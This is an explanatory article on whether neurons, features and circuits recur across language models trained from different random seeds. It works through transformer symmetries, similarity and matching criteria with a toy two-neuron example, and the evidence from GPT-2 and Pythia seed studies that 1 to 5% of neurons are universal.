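# How many neurons, features and circuits recur across random seeds in language models

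## What changes when a language model is trained again from a different random seed?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. A random number generator sets their initial values. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, so it determines those values and every later random choice. Two models trained with the same design, data and settings but different seeds predict text about equally well, though their weights look unrelated when compared number by number.

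Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to break trained networks into components people can understand, study whether the two networks also work the same way inside. This matters because they need to explain a component only once if it appears in every run, whereas an explanation of a component that appears by chance with one seed applies only to that network.

### The parts of a transformer

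Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits this kind of analysis. At every token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer applies a linear projection to it, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

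There are two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. The head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one, and the resulting weights over the earlier tokens, called the attention pattern, determine where it copies from. Two further matrices (value and output) determine what the head copies and how it adds this to the stream. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that each head can be treated as a separate unit, because the output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs.

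The other kind is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step, the $\mathbf{W}$ are weight matrices, the $\mathbf{b}$ are constant offsets (biases), and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In the models they study it is the GELU, a smooth curve that suppresses most negative inputs. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that comes out of $\sigma$. Row $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate neuron $j$, and column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ determines what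 the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. There are a lot of them: the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 98,304.

Features and circuits are less tangible than neurons because nobody builds them into the architecture. Both terms, in their present sense, come from work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, typically one that responds to some describable property of the input. Sometimes the direction coincides with a single neuron, but often it doesn't. For example, one neuron in the vision network they studied responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team could find nothing that these have in common. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that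 connect them.

### What the seed fixes

A seed usually controls the starting value of every weight and the order in which the network sees its training text. "Order" can understate the second difference. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "batch composition" instead, because its training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so two seeds produce different sequences rather than the same ones in a different order.

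A training run can be fully repeatable if the seed is fixed. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained the same GPT-2-style model twice, on different machines and more than a month apart, and got bit-for-bit identical weights.

Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a training run, smaller than a change of size, architecture or data. Studies of recurrence start with seeds for this reason. A neuron that doesn't reappear under a new seed probably wouldn't reappear under a new architecture either, so agreement between seeds gives a rough upper bound on agreement across larger changes.

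A smaller change is to reseed only the initial weights or only the data order. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did something like this with small character-level transformers and measured how far the resulting models' predictions differed. Changing the data order as well as the initial weights increased the disagreement by only about 4% on average. Data order still matters, though. In a second experiment, several runs shared their starting weights and an initial stretch of training, then received different data orders. The fitted curve implies that sharing the first 0.5% of training removes about 8% of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. So changing either the initial weights or the data order seems to be nearly enough by itself to make two runs produce different models.

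*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the subject areas of the training examples that contribute most and least to learning at each stage. These subject areas were highly consistent across runs that differed only in initial weights, and perhaps slightly less consistent across runs that differed only in data order.

### Why position does not identify a part

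The obvious way to compare two runs would be to take neuron 5 of layer 3 in each and check whether they do the same thing. This fails because the numbering of neurons carries no meaning. Suppose one shuffles the neurons of an MLP layer with a permutation matrix $\mathbf{P}$, reordering the rows of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$, the entries of $\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ to match, a transformation that *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) sets out. Then

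$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ applies the same function to every coordinate, so shuffling the coordinates before or after applying it gives the same result. The second step works because $\mathbf{P}^{\top}$ undoes $\mathbf{P}$. The network therefore computes exactly what it did before. This means a layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and which one a run reaches depends arbitrarily on its starting weights.

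With GELU, reordering the neurons is the only freedom of this kind. Because GELU is nonlinear, other weights cannot compensate for mixing two neurons together. A neuron therefore keeps its identity even though its position in the layer can change, so it makes sense to ask how many individual neurons recur across seeds.

Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the layer's output, because the layer only sums their outputs, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. Unlike with neurons, one can also multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in its key matrix, and do the same with its value and output matrices. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both changes, though some schemes for encoding token position restrict the first. Two heads can therefore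 compute the same function with very different weight matrices, so a fair comparison has to use something these changes don't affect, such as the attention pattern.

The residual stream is looser again. Every layer reads it and writes to it through linear maps, so Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. They reached this by setting aside normalization, the rescaling that a transformer applies to the stream before each layer reads it. Whether the symmetry is exact depends on the kind of normalization:

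- RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change a vector's length, and in *ARO* (2026) the symmetry is exact.
- LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, and most rotations change that average. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that GPT-2 tolerates a reordering of the stream's coordinates but not independent flips of their signs. For LayerNorm and biases generally, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats continuous symmetries as approximate, or as reduced to a smaller set.

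Individual coordinates of the residual stream are distinctive in trained models, which is unexpected if any rotation of the stream is as good as any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, rules out LayerNorm as the cause and provisionally traces the effect to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. But even if Adam makes coordinates distinctive within a run, that gives no reason to expect coordinate 5 to carry the same information in two runs. Comparisons of the stream therefore have to use directions or whole subspaces. Every comparison also needs a rule for pairing parts and an estimate of how many pairs would arise by chance.

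### The universality hypothesis

The idea that many such pairs exist is called universality. Olah and colleagues proposed it as the third of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, kept appearing in image networks of several architectures. They worried that two units might be strongly correlated without being the same feature, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies. They thought that settling whether the claim is true would require characterising several features properly, finding them in many models, and showing that the same weights connect them in each.

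They wrote that if the claim were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

The claim is ambiguous because two networks can be alike in several senses. Gurnee and colleagues separate four. Functional universality means that the networks produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Algorithmic universality means that they compute those outputs by the same steps. For transformers trained to sort strings, it would mean that they always learn the same sorting procedure. Representational universality means that their internal vectors contain the same information, such as a token's absolute position in the text. Implementation universality is the most demanding,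 since it requires individual components to specialise in the same way, so that every run produces, for example, a neuron for French text.

Two runs can agree partly at any of these levels, and they can agree at one level but not another. For example, both might track position, one with a single dedicated neuron and the other with a pattern spread over fifty. They would then agree in representation but not in implementation. Most of the disagreement over how universal language models are is easier to follow if you know which level a given number refers to.

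### Models trained from several seeds

Training a language model many times is expensive, and few groups have done it and released the results. Much of the evidence on recurrence comes from two collections of such models.

The older comes from Mistral, a Stanford University training codebase unrelated to the French company of that name. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) released five copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and five of GPT-2 medium (355 million), each with its own seed. All ten trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for 400,000 steps, with 610 checkpoints saved per run. Many early runs crashed when numbers in the attention layers overflowed, and after fixing this the team still suspected "structural flaws" in some of the finished models. Gurnee and colleagues counted recurring neurons in these networks.

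PolyPythias, the larger collection, extends EleutherAI's Pythia family of open models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, it has ten runs per size and fifty in all. Each run trains for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a large English text collection, and has 154 checkpoints. The 160-million-parameter model has six additional runs, three that change only the data seed and three that change only the weight seed. van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million because of the cost. They mention that another group trained ten seeds at 7 billion parameters, but those checkpoints were not public.

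### How alike the runs are from the outside

Van der Wal and colleagues found that PolyPythias models of the same size generally had consistent accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks across seeds. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which had sudden spikes in training loss and ended up clearly worse. Researchers comparing the internals of 410M models should check whether their sample includes these two, since they mix the effect of the seed with that of a training failure.

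Two runs that get the same share of questions right still differ on a fair number of individual questions. The same team measured agreement question by question with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between seeds, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5.

One can also compare the full probability distributions over the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for five PolyPythias seeds at each model size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. For about the first 16 training steps, all the models predict every token with nearly equal probability. By step 256 they have learned how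 frequent each word is, and their predictions are very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as they begin to use context, their predictions diverge sharply, even though each model keeps improving. After that they slowly converge again, faster in the larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. Most of the final disagreement is on rare words and content words such as nouns and verbs, rather than common function words.

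Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured these differences on a common scale in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. At the end of training, the divergence between seven seeds of the 410M model (excluding the two faulty ones) was about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Between Pythia models of different sizes it ranged from 0.15 to 1.7, and compressing a model's weights to 8 bits typically produced 0.44, though in a different set of models. A new seed is a small change by comparison. They also found that late in single training runs the weights still drifted much like a random walk while the output distribution barely changed, which is consistent with many different weight settings computing nearly the same function.

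Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models of equal size falls slowly as the models grow. It falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models ten times larger would disagree only 17 to 37% less. Some of their model families differ in more than the seed, but the exponent for Pythia models trained from different seeds is 0.138, which is within that range.

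Among these studies that reseeded their own models, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 talk by Smith, Reddy and Schwab listed by the American Physical Society, used the largest. They trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on data like that used for current high-performing models, along with variants that differed in initial weights, data order, or the subset of data they saw. The variants had different output distributions, which grew more similar during training. The abstract gives no figures, so one can't tell whether the gap at 1.7 billion parameters is as small as the trend from the smaller models would predict.

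## When do two parts of different networks count as the same part?

The outputs of two runs are directly comparable because the 500th output is the score of the same token in both. Activations inside the networks have no such shared labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty ways of comparing these activations. The methods differ largely in which changes to a network leave the similarity score the same.

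Measuring what share of a network's parts recurs requires a matching criterion, which involves five choices: the unit to compare, a measure of similarity, a rule for pairing units, a threshold above which a pair counts as a match, and a baseline for what chance would produce. Researchers can reasonably make each choice differently, so the answer for the same two networks can range from every neuron recurring to none, even in a very small example.

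Suppose that one layer of network A has just two neurons, with activations $x$ and $y$. Over a large sample of text both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. The same layer of network B also has two neurons, with activations

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If $x$ is high on French text and $y$ is high on legal text, then $u$ is high on text that is either, and $v$ is high on French text that isn't legal and low on legal text that isn't French. Like $x$ and $y$, they are uncorrelated with variance 1. The two layers carry exactly the same information, because $x = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. (A real GELU neuron could not go as far below zero as $v$ does, but the arithmetic is easier this way.)

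### The unit

The unit can be a neuron, a set of neurons, an attention head, a direction in the residual stream or the whole stream vector. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), two sets of neurons match if every neuron in either set is, within some tolerance, a linear combination of the neurons in the other. In the example, $x$ alone matches neither $u$ nor $v$, but the pair $\{x, y\}$ matches $\{u, v\}$ exactly. The paper found hardly any matches between single neurons or small sets in image-classification networks, even in the layers nearest the input and output.

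One also has to decide where to look for a counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues search every layer of the other network. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early study of four image networks trained from different seeds, compares only neurons in the same layer. A wider search can raise the best score but not lower it. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that scores rose slightly when a head could match heads in any layer, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates.

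### The similarity measure

**Pearson correlation of activations.** One runs the same text through both networks and records the activation $a_i$ of neuron $i$ in the first and $b_j$ of neuron $j$ in the second at every token:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Rescaling a neuron or shifting it by a constant doesn't change $r_{ij}$. Because correlation might miss nonlinear relationships, Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which can detect those too. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

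In the example, $x$ correlates at 0.71 with both $u$ and $v$, and $y$ correlates at 0.71 with $u$ and at −0.71 with $v$. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so each neuron predicts only half the variance of its counterpart.

The minus sign matters if the criterion uses signed correlation. Suppose we replace $u$ with $-u$ in network B, which leaves the information in the layer unchanged. Now $y$ correlates at −0.71 with both of B's neurons, so it still has a counterpart under absolute correlation but not under signed correlation. The right criterion depends on the unit. GELU suppresses negative inputs, so a neuron and its mirror image are not interchangeable, and Gurnee and colleagues use signed correlation. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compare coordinates of the residual stream, where no such nonlinearity applies.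 They match on absolute correlation and then correct the sign of each pair.

**Cosine of weight vectors.** This compares what two neurons read or write, and needs no text:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\|}$$

Comparing two neurons by the cosine similarity of their weights only makes sense if both weight vectors belong to the same space, and two separately trained networks don't share one. Suppose neurons $x$ and $y$ in network A have perpendicular input weights. We copy the network exactly, except that we rotate the copy's residual stream by 90 degrees in the plane of those two vectors. Every neuron's activations still correlate perfectly with those of its copy. But the cosine between the input weights of $x$ and those of its copy is 0, while the cosine between the input weights of $y$ and those of the copy of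 $x$ is 1, so matching neurons by weights would pair the wrong ones.

Gurnee and colleagues use the cosine similarity between weights to look for near-duplicate neurons within one network. The measure also works for comparing two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Comparing weights between training runs requires aligning the two residual streams first.

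**Cosine of attention patterns.** The rows and columns of an attention pattern are positions in the prompt, which are the same for every network that splits text into tokens the same way. Bali and colleagues flatten the pattern $A_h(p)$ of head $h$ on prompt $p$ into one long vector and average the cosine over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$s(h, h') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(\mathrm{vec}\,A_h(p),\ \mathrm{vec}\,A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

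The cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns compares where the heads copy from but not what they copy. It also tends to be high, because attention weights are never negative and heads often put most of their attention on the first token. If two heads each put 80% of their attention there and the remaining 20% on a single other token, different for each head, the cosine similarity for that row of the pattern is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

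**Centered kernel alignment (CKA).** This scores whole layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, collect the activations into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with a row per input and a column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

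where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Equivalently, one computes the dot product between every pair of inputs within each network and checks how well the two resulting tables agree. Rotating a layer doesn't change these dot products, so CKA for A and B is exactly 1. The score gives no information about individual neurons. It also weights directions by their variance, so a few large directions can dominate it, and one can push it up or down a long way without much effect on what a network does.

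**Linear regression.** A looser measure is the share of variance in $X$ that the best linear map from $Y$ explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \|X - YW\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

$R^2$ is also 1 for A and B. If we halve the size of $v$, $R^2$ stays at 1 because the linear map can double it again, while CKA falls to 0.86. Kornblith and colleagues argue that such differences in size should count, since networks trained from different seeds tend to have the same large directions. They also prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score for all activations that are linearly independent across inputs. Regression on too little text can therefore give a perfect score even when the layers are unrelated.

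**The Procrustes rotation.** Between one-to-one pairing of neurons and an arbitrary linear map lies the best rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, scale $X$ and $Y$ to the same overall size and define the Procrustes distance as

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F$$

The matrix $Q$ that attains the minimum is the Procrustes rotation. One can compute it directly: if $Y^\top X$ has the singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^\top$, then $Q = U V^\top$. For A and B the distance is 0, with

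$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $Q$ is strictly a reflection, because its determinant is −1. The usual definition allows both rotations and reflections, but *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out that much of the literature on comparing shapes allows only rotations. Under that restriction, A and B would come out as different as two unrelated networks, because every rotation of $(x, y)$ has correlations with $u$ and $v$ that sum to zero. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the restriction makes almost no difference, because it only affects the direction in which the networks agree least.

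*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalization, the Procrustes distance between two layers gives upper and lower bounds on the average distance between the signals decoded from them. A small Procrustes distance therefore means that the decoded signals are similar on average.

### The pairing rule

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between unit $i$ in network A and unit $j$ in network B, on the chosen measure. The simplest rule is best match, which gives each unit $i$ the score $\max_j s_{ij}$. Li and colleagues used this rule and called it semi-matching, a term from graph theory. Gurnee and colleagues and Bali and colleagues use it for language models. Several units may share one partner, and matching from A to B can give a different result from matching from B to A.

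Khosla and Williams object that best match makes wide layers look similar to everything. For example, A and B both perfectly match a network C with four neurons, $x$, $y$, $u$ and $v$, though they match each other only at 0.71. Chance also inflates the score, since the maximum over thousands of candidates will be somewhat high even if none is a real counterpart. De Varda and colleagues deal with this by choosing each pair on one part of their sentences and scoring it on another.

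*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, mutual nearest neighbours, which keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. A looser version requires each to be among the other's $k$ best matches. The strict version prevents neurons from sharing a partner, but it sets no minimum similarity, so two weakly correlated neurons count as a match if neither has a better option. The result is also unstable when several candidates are about equally good. Under absolute correlation, all four pairs in the example tie at 0.71, and the number of mutual pairs is two, one or zero depending on how one breaks the ties.

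One-to-one matching assigns every unit a different partner so as to maximise the total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all reorderings of the $N$ units. Trying all $N!$ of them is hopeless, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. In the example, signed correlation settles the matter: pairing $x$ with $v$ and $y$ with $u$ gives an average of 0.71, while the other assignment gives 0. With absolute correlation, both give 0.71.

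One-to-one matching forces some neurons into bad pairs. Li and colleagues found that it agreed with best match, which pairs each neuron with its most similar counterpart, for most units, but often gave much worse pairs where the two differed. They suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover a set of face features and the other five, leaving the sixth paired with something almost unrelated. One-to-one matching also requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams' soft matching removes that restriction by letting a neuron split its weight among several partners, while giving every neuron in a layer the same total weight.

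### The threshold

Most counts of recurring units are counts of scores above some number $\tau$:

$$\text{share recurring} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : \max_j s_{ij} > \tau \,\}$$

In the example, all the neurons recur at $\tau = 0.5$, and none at $\tau = 0.8$. Real scores are more spread out, but the share of neurons that recur still depends on $\tau$. In the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues claim no principled basis for their own threshold of 0.5. It's more informative to report the whole distribution of scores, or at least how the share changes with $\tau$.

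### The baseline

A score of 0.71 means little until one knows what unrelated parts would score. The usual baseline for neurons is a random rotation. One replaces the neurons of the second network with random mixtures of themselves, which preserves the information in the layer but destroys the identity of each neuron, and then repeats the matching. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the result to get the excess correlation of neuron $i$:

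$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_{j} r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j} \bar{r}_{ij}^{(m)} \Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of other runs, $r$ is the ordinary correlation and $\bar{r}$ is the correlation with the rotated neurons. This is the quantity to which they apply their threshold when counting recurring neurons in GPT-2.

In the example, a random rotation of B gives two mixtures whose correlations with $x$ are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ for a random angle $\theta$. The larger of the two absolute values lies between 0.71 and 1, and its average is

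$$\frac{4}{\pi} \int_0^{\pi/4} \cos\theta \, d\theta = \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\pi} \approx 0.90$$

The excess is therefore 0.71 − 0.90 = −0.19, which is worse than chance. Almost any other mixture of B's neurons would resemble A's neurons more closely than B's own neurons do. With signed correlation, the baseline drops to 0.45 because random rotations also scramble signs. The excess is then +0.26, so the same two networks match better than chance.

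The baseline is this high only because the layer is so small. A layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. If they were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the best absolute correlation between one of them and any neuron in a randomly rotated copy of the layer would average about 0.06, and a score of 0.71 would be remarkable. Real neurons are correlated, which raises the baseline, so one has to measure it.

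In de Varda and colleagues' study of residual-stream coordinates, it accounts for nearly all of the score. They compared a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with twelve others, one of which differed only in its seed. The coordinates as trained had an average correlation of 0.27 with their matches, compared to 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was positive for all twelve pairs, so it is probably real, but reporting 0.27 alone would be very misleading. The pair differing only in seed scored 0.30, with a drop of similar size after rotation. The team also searched for the rotation that would maximise the score, which gives a ceiling, and the trained coordinates fell far short of it. (For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding ceiling is the match rate between two autoencoders trained on the same network from different seeds.)

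Dravid and colleagues also ran their matching on untrained networks, to check whether the architecture and the search procedure would produce pairs by themselves, and found few. They then shuffled the token positions of one trained network, so that each neuron kept its distribution of activations but no longer lined up with the same text as the neurons in the other network. Between 20 and 100 pairs survived, in models with tens of thousands of neurons or more. In the example, shuffling would reduce every correlation to about 0, so the score of 0.71 is far above the shuffled baseline but below the rotated one. The first comparison shows that the layers respond to the same text, and the second shows that their individual neurons don't correspond.

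| Criterion | Result for A and B | What a high score establishes | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, absolute correlation | 0.71 for every neuron | Some neuron in the other network is active on similar text | Several neurons may share that partner |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0, 1 or 2 pairs | Neither neuron has a better partner | The correlation may be weak |
| One-to-one matching, signed | 0.71 on average | One layer is close to a reordering of the other | What the neurons write to the stream |
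| Excess over random rotation | −0.19 absolute, +0.26 signed | Neurons match better than arbitrary mixtures would | Part of each neuron's activity |
| Procrustes distance | 0 (identical) | The layers agree up to rotation and reflection | Which neuron carries what |
| Linear CKA | 1 | Inputs have the same relative positions in both layers | Directions with little variance |
| Linear regression | 1 | One can compute the first layer from the second | The relative size of directions |

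### Resemblance and causal tests

All the measures so far are of resemblance, which can be computed without intervening on either network. But two neurons that are active on exactly the same text may write different things to the residual stream, and so have different functions. Klabunde and colleagues point out that whole layers with similar activations can also lead to different outputs, and that networks with similar outputs can have quite different activations.

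Finding out what a part does requires changing it. The simplest way is ablation, which removes the part's contribution and measures the effect. Bali and colleagues remove one head at a time and record how much worse the model predicts text. Gurnee and colleagues use a more targeted ablation, deleting one neuron's contribution from the input of a single attention head and measuring how the head's attention to the first token changes.

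Suppose the later layers of both example networks need only $x$. In A, removing the neuron $x$ destroys the signal, and removing $y$ has no effect. In B, the later layers have to recover $x$ by computing $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing $u$ leaves them with $(x-y)/2$, which is half of the original signal mixed with an equal amount of $y$, and removing $v$ does similar damage. So $x$ and $u$ count as the same neuron at a threshold of 0.5, but ablating them has different effects. Ablation can also miss a part that does the work in normal operation, because transformers contain backup components that take over when the main one fails.

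The alternative is to transplant activations. Model stitching runs the early layers of one network, passes their output through a trained linear map, and feeds the result to the later layers of the other. If the combined network predicts almost as well as the originals, the later layers can use the other network's representation. Stitching A to B would work perfectly, since a linear map converts one layer into the other exactly, but transplanting a single neuron would not, because the best replacement for $u$ using $x$ alone is $0.71x$, which loses half of $u$'s variance. For circuits, the usual transplant is an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as the proposed circuit predicts.

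But causal tests take too much computation to run on every pair of neurons. Two copies of GPT-2 medium form nearly ten billion pairs, so Gurnee and colleagues screen every pair using correlations and intervene only on a few neurons that look interesting.

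## How many single neurons recur across seeds?

The usual figure is 1 to 5% of neurons. It comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who compared every neuron in one GPT-2 model with every neuron in four others that differed only in seed. They call neurons that pass their test universal, and found them unusually easy to interpret. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, later found a similar share in the smaller GPT-2 models. Both results depend heavily on a cutoff with no principled basis and on treating neurons one at a time.

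### Correlating every pair of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared the five Stanford runs of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, using run a as the reference. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set through all five, in stretches of 512 tokens, and left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text. They computed the Pearson correlation between each of the 98,304 neurons in run a and each of the 98,304 neurons in every other run, about 39 billion correlations in total.

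Storing the activations of just two models would take around 39 terabytes at two bytes per number. (Their own figure is 36 petabytes, which looks like a slip in the unit.) They avoided this by rewriting the correlation between neurons $x$ and $y$ over $n$ tokens as

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

One can update each sum while processing the text, without storing the activations. The only large object left in memory is the table of sums $\sum_t x_t y_t$, with one entry per pair of neurons.

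From these correlations they computed each neuron's excess correlation. For each of the four other runs, they took the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in that run and subtracted its highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons, then averaged the four differences. They made the mixtures by multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which is close to a rotation in a layer this wide.

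A neuron with a good counterpart in one run usually has one in all four, so the average over runs rarely hides large differences between them. Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's best correlation in each of the four runs and compared the highest of these with the lowest. The mean gap was 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over those with an excess above 0.5. The small gaps suggest that neurons with good counterparts come more from the data and architecture than from the particular seed.

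### The count

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, though the paper reports 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small, which is where "1 to 5%" comes from.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so 4.16% is about 1,530 of them, which is more than in the medium model even though that model has nearly three times as many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the share falls as models grow but left the question open, and Dravid and colleagues have since fitted a power law to the number of matched neurons across model sizes. Size can't fully explain the differences in share, though, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of the share. The two models differ in training text, in how they encode token position, and in dropout (randomly switching off parts of the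 network during training), which only the GPT-2 models used.

Matched neurons also tend to sit at similar depths. The search covered all layers, so a neuron in layer 3 of run a could have had its best match in layer 20 of run b. For each layer of run a, the team calculated the share of neurons whose best match was in each layer of the other runs, and the matches clustered around the same depth. They call this depth specialization. A later study could therefore compare each layer only with the same and neighbouring layers, which would cut the number of layer pairs in a 24-layer model from 576 to 70, making it easier to study larger models.

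### What a recurring neuron looks like

Gurnee and colleagues ranked each neuron within its layer on several statistics. Most of these describe the neuron's pre-activation, the input to the GELU.

Neurons that recur have a large negative bias, so their pre-activation is below zero on most tokens, where GELU suppresses it. Their pre-activations also have high skew (a long positive tail) and high kurtosis (much of the variation comes from extreme values). A typical recurring neuron is therefore inactive on almost all tokens and very active on a few. Other neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a normal distribution, as one would expect if a neuron adds up many small unrelated influences.

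Recurring neurons also have large weights. Weight decay penalizes the size of weights during training, so large weights presumably persist only if they improve the model's predictions.

Almost all neurons that are active on most tokens have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, so they partly cancel the signal they read. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlation. The team did not know why.

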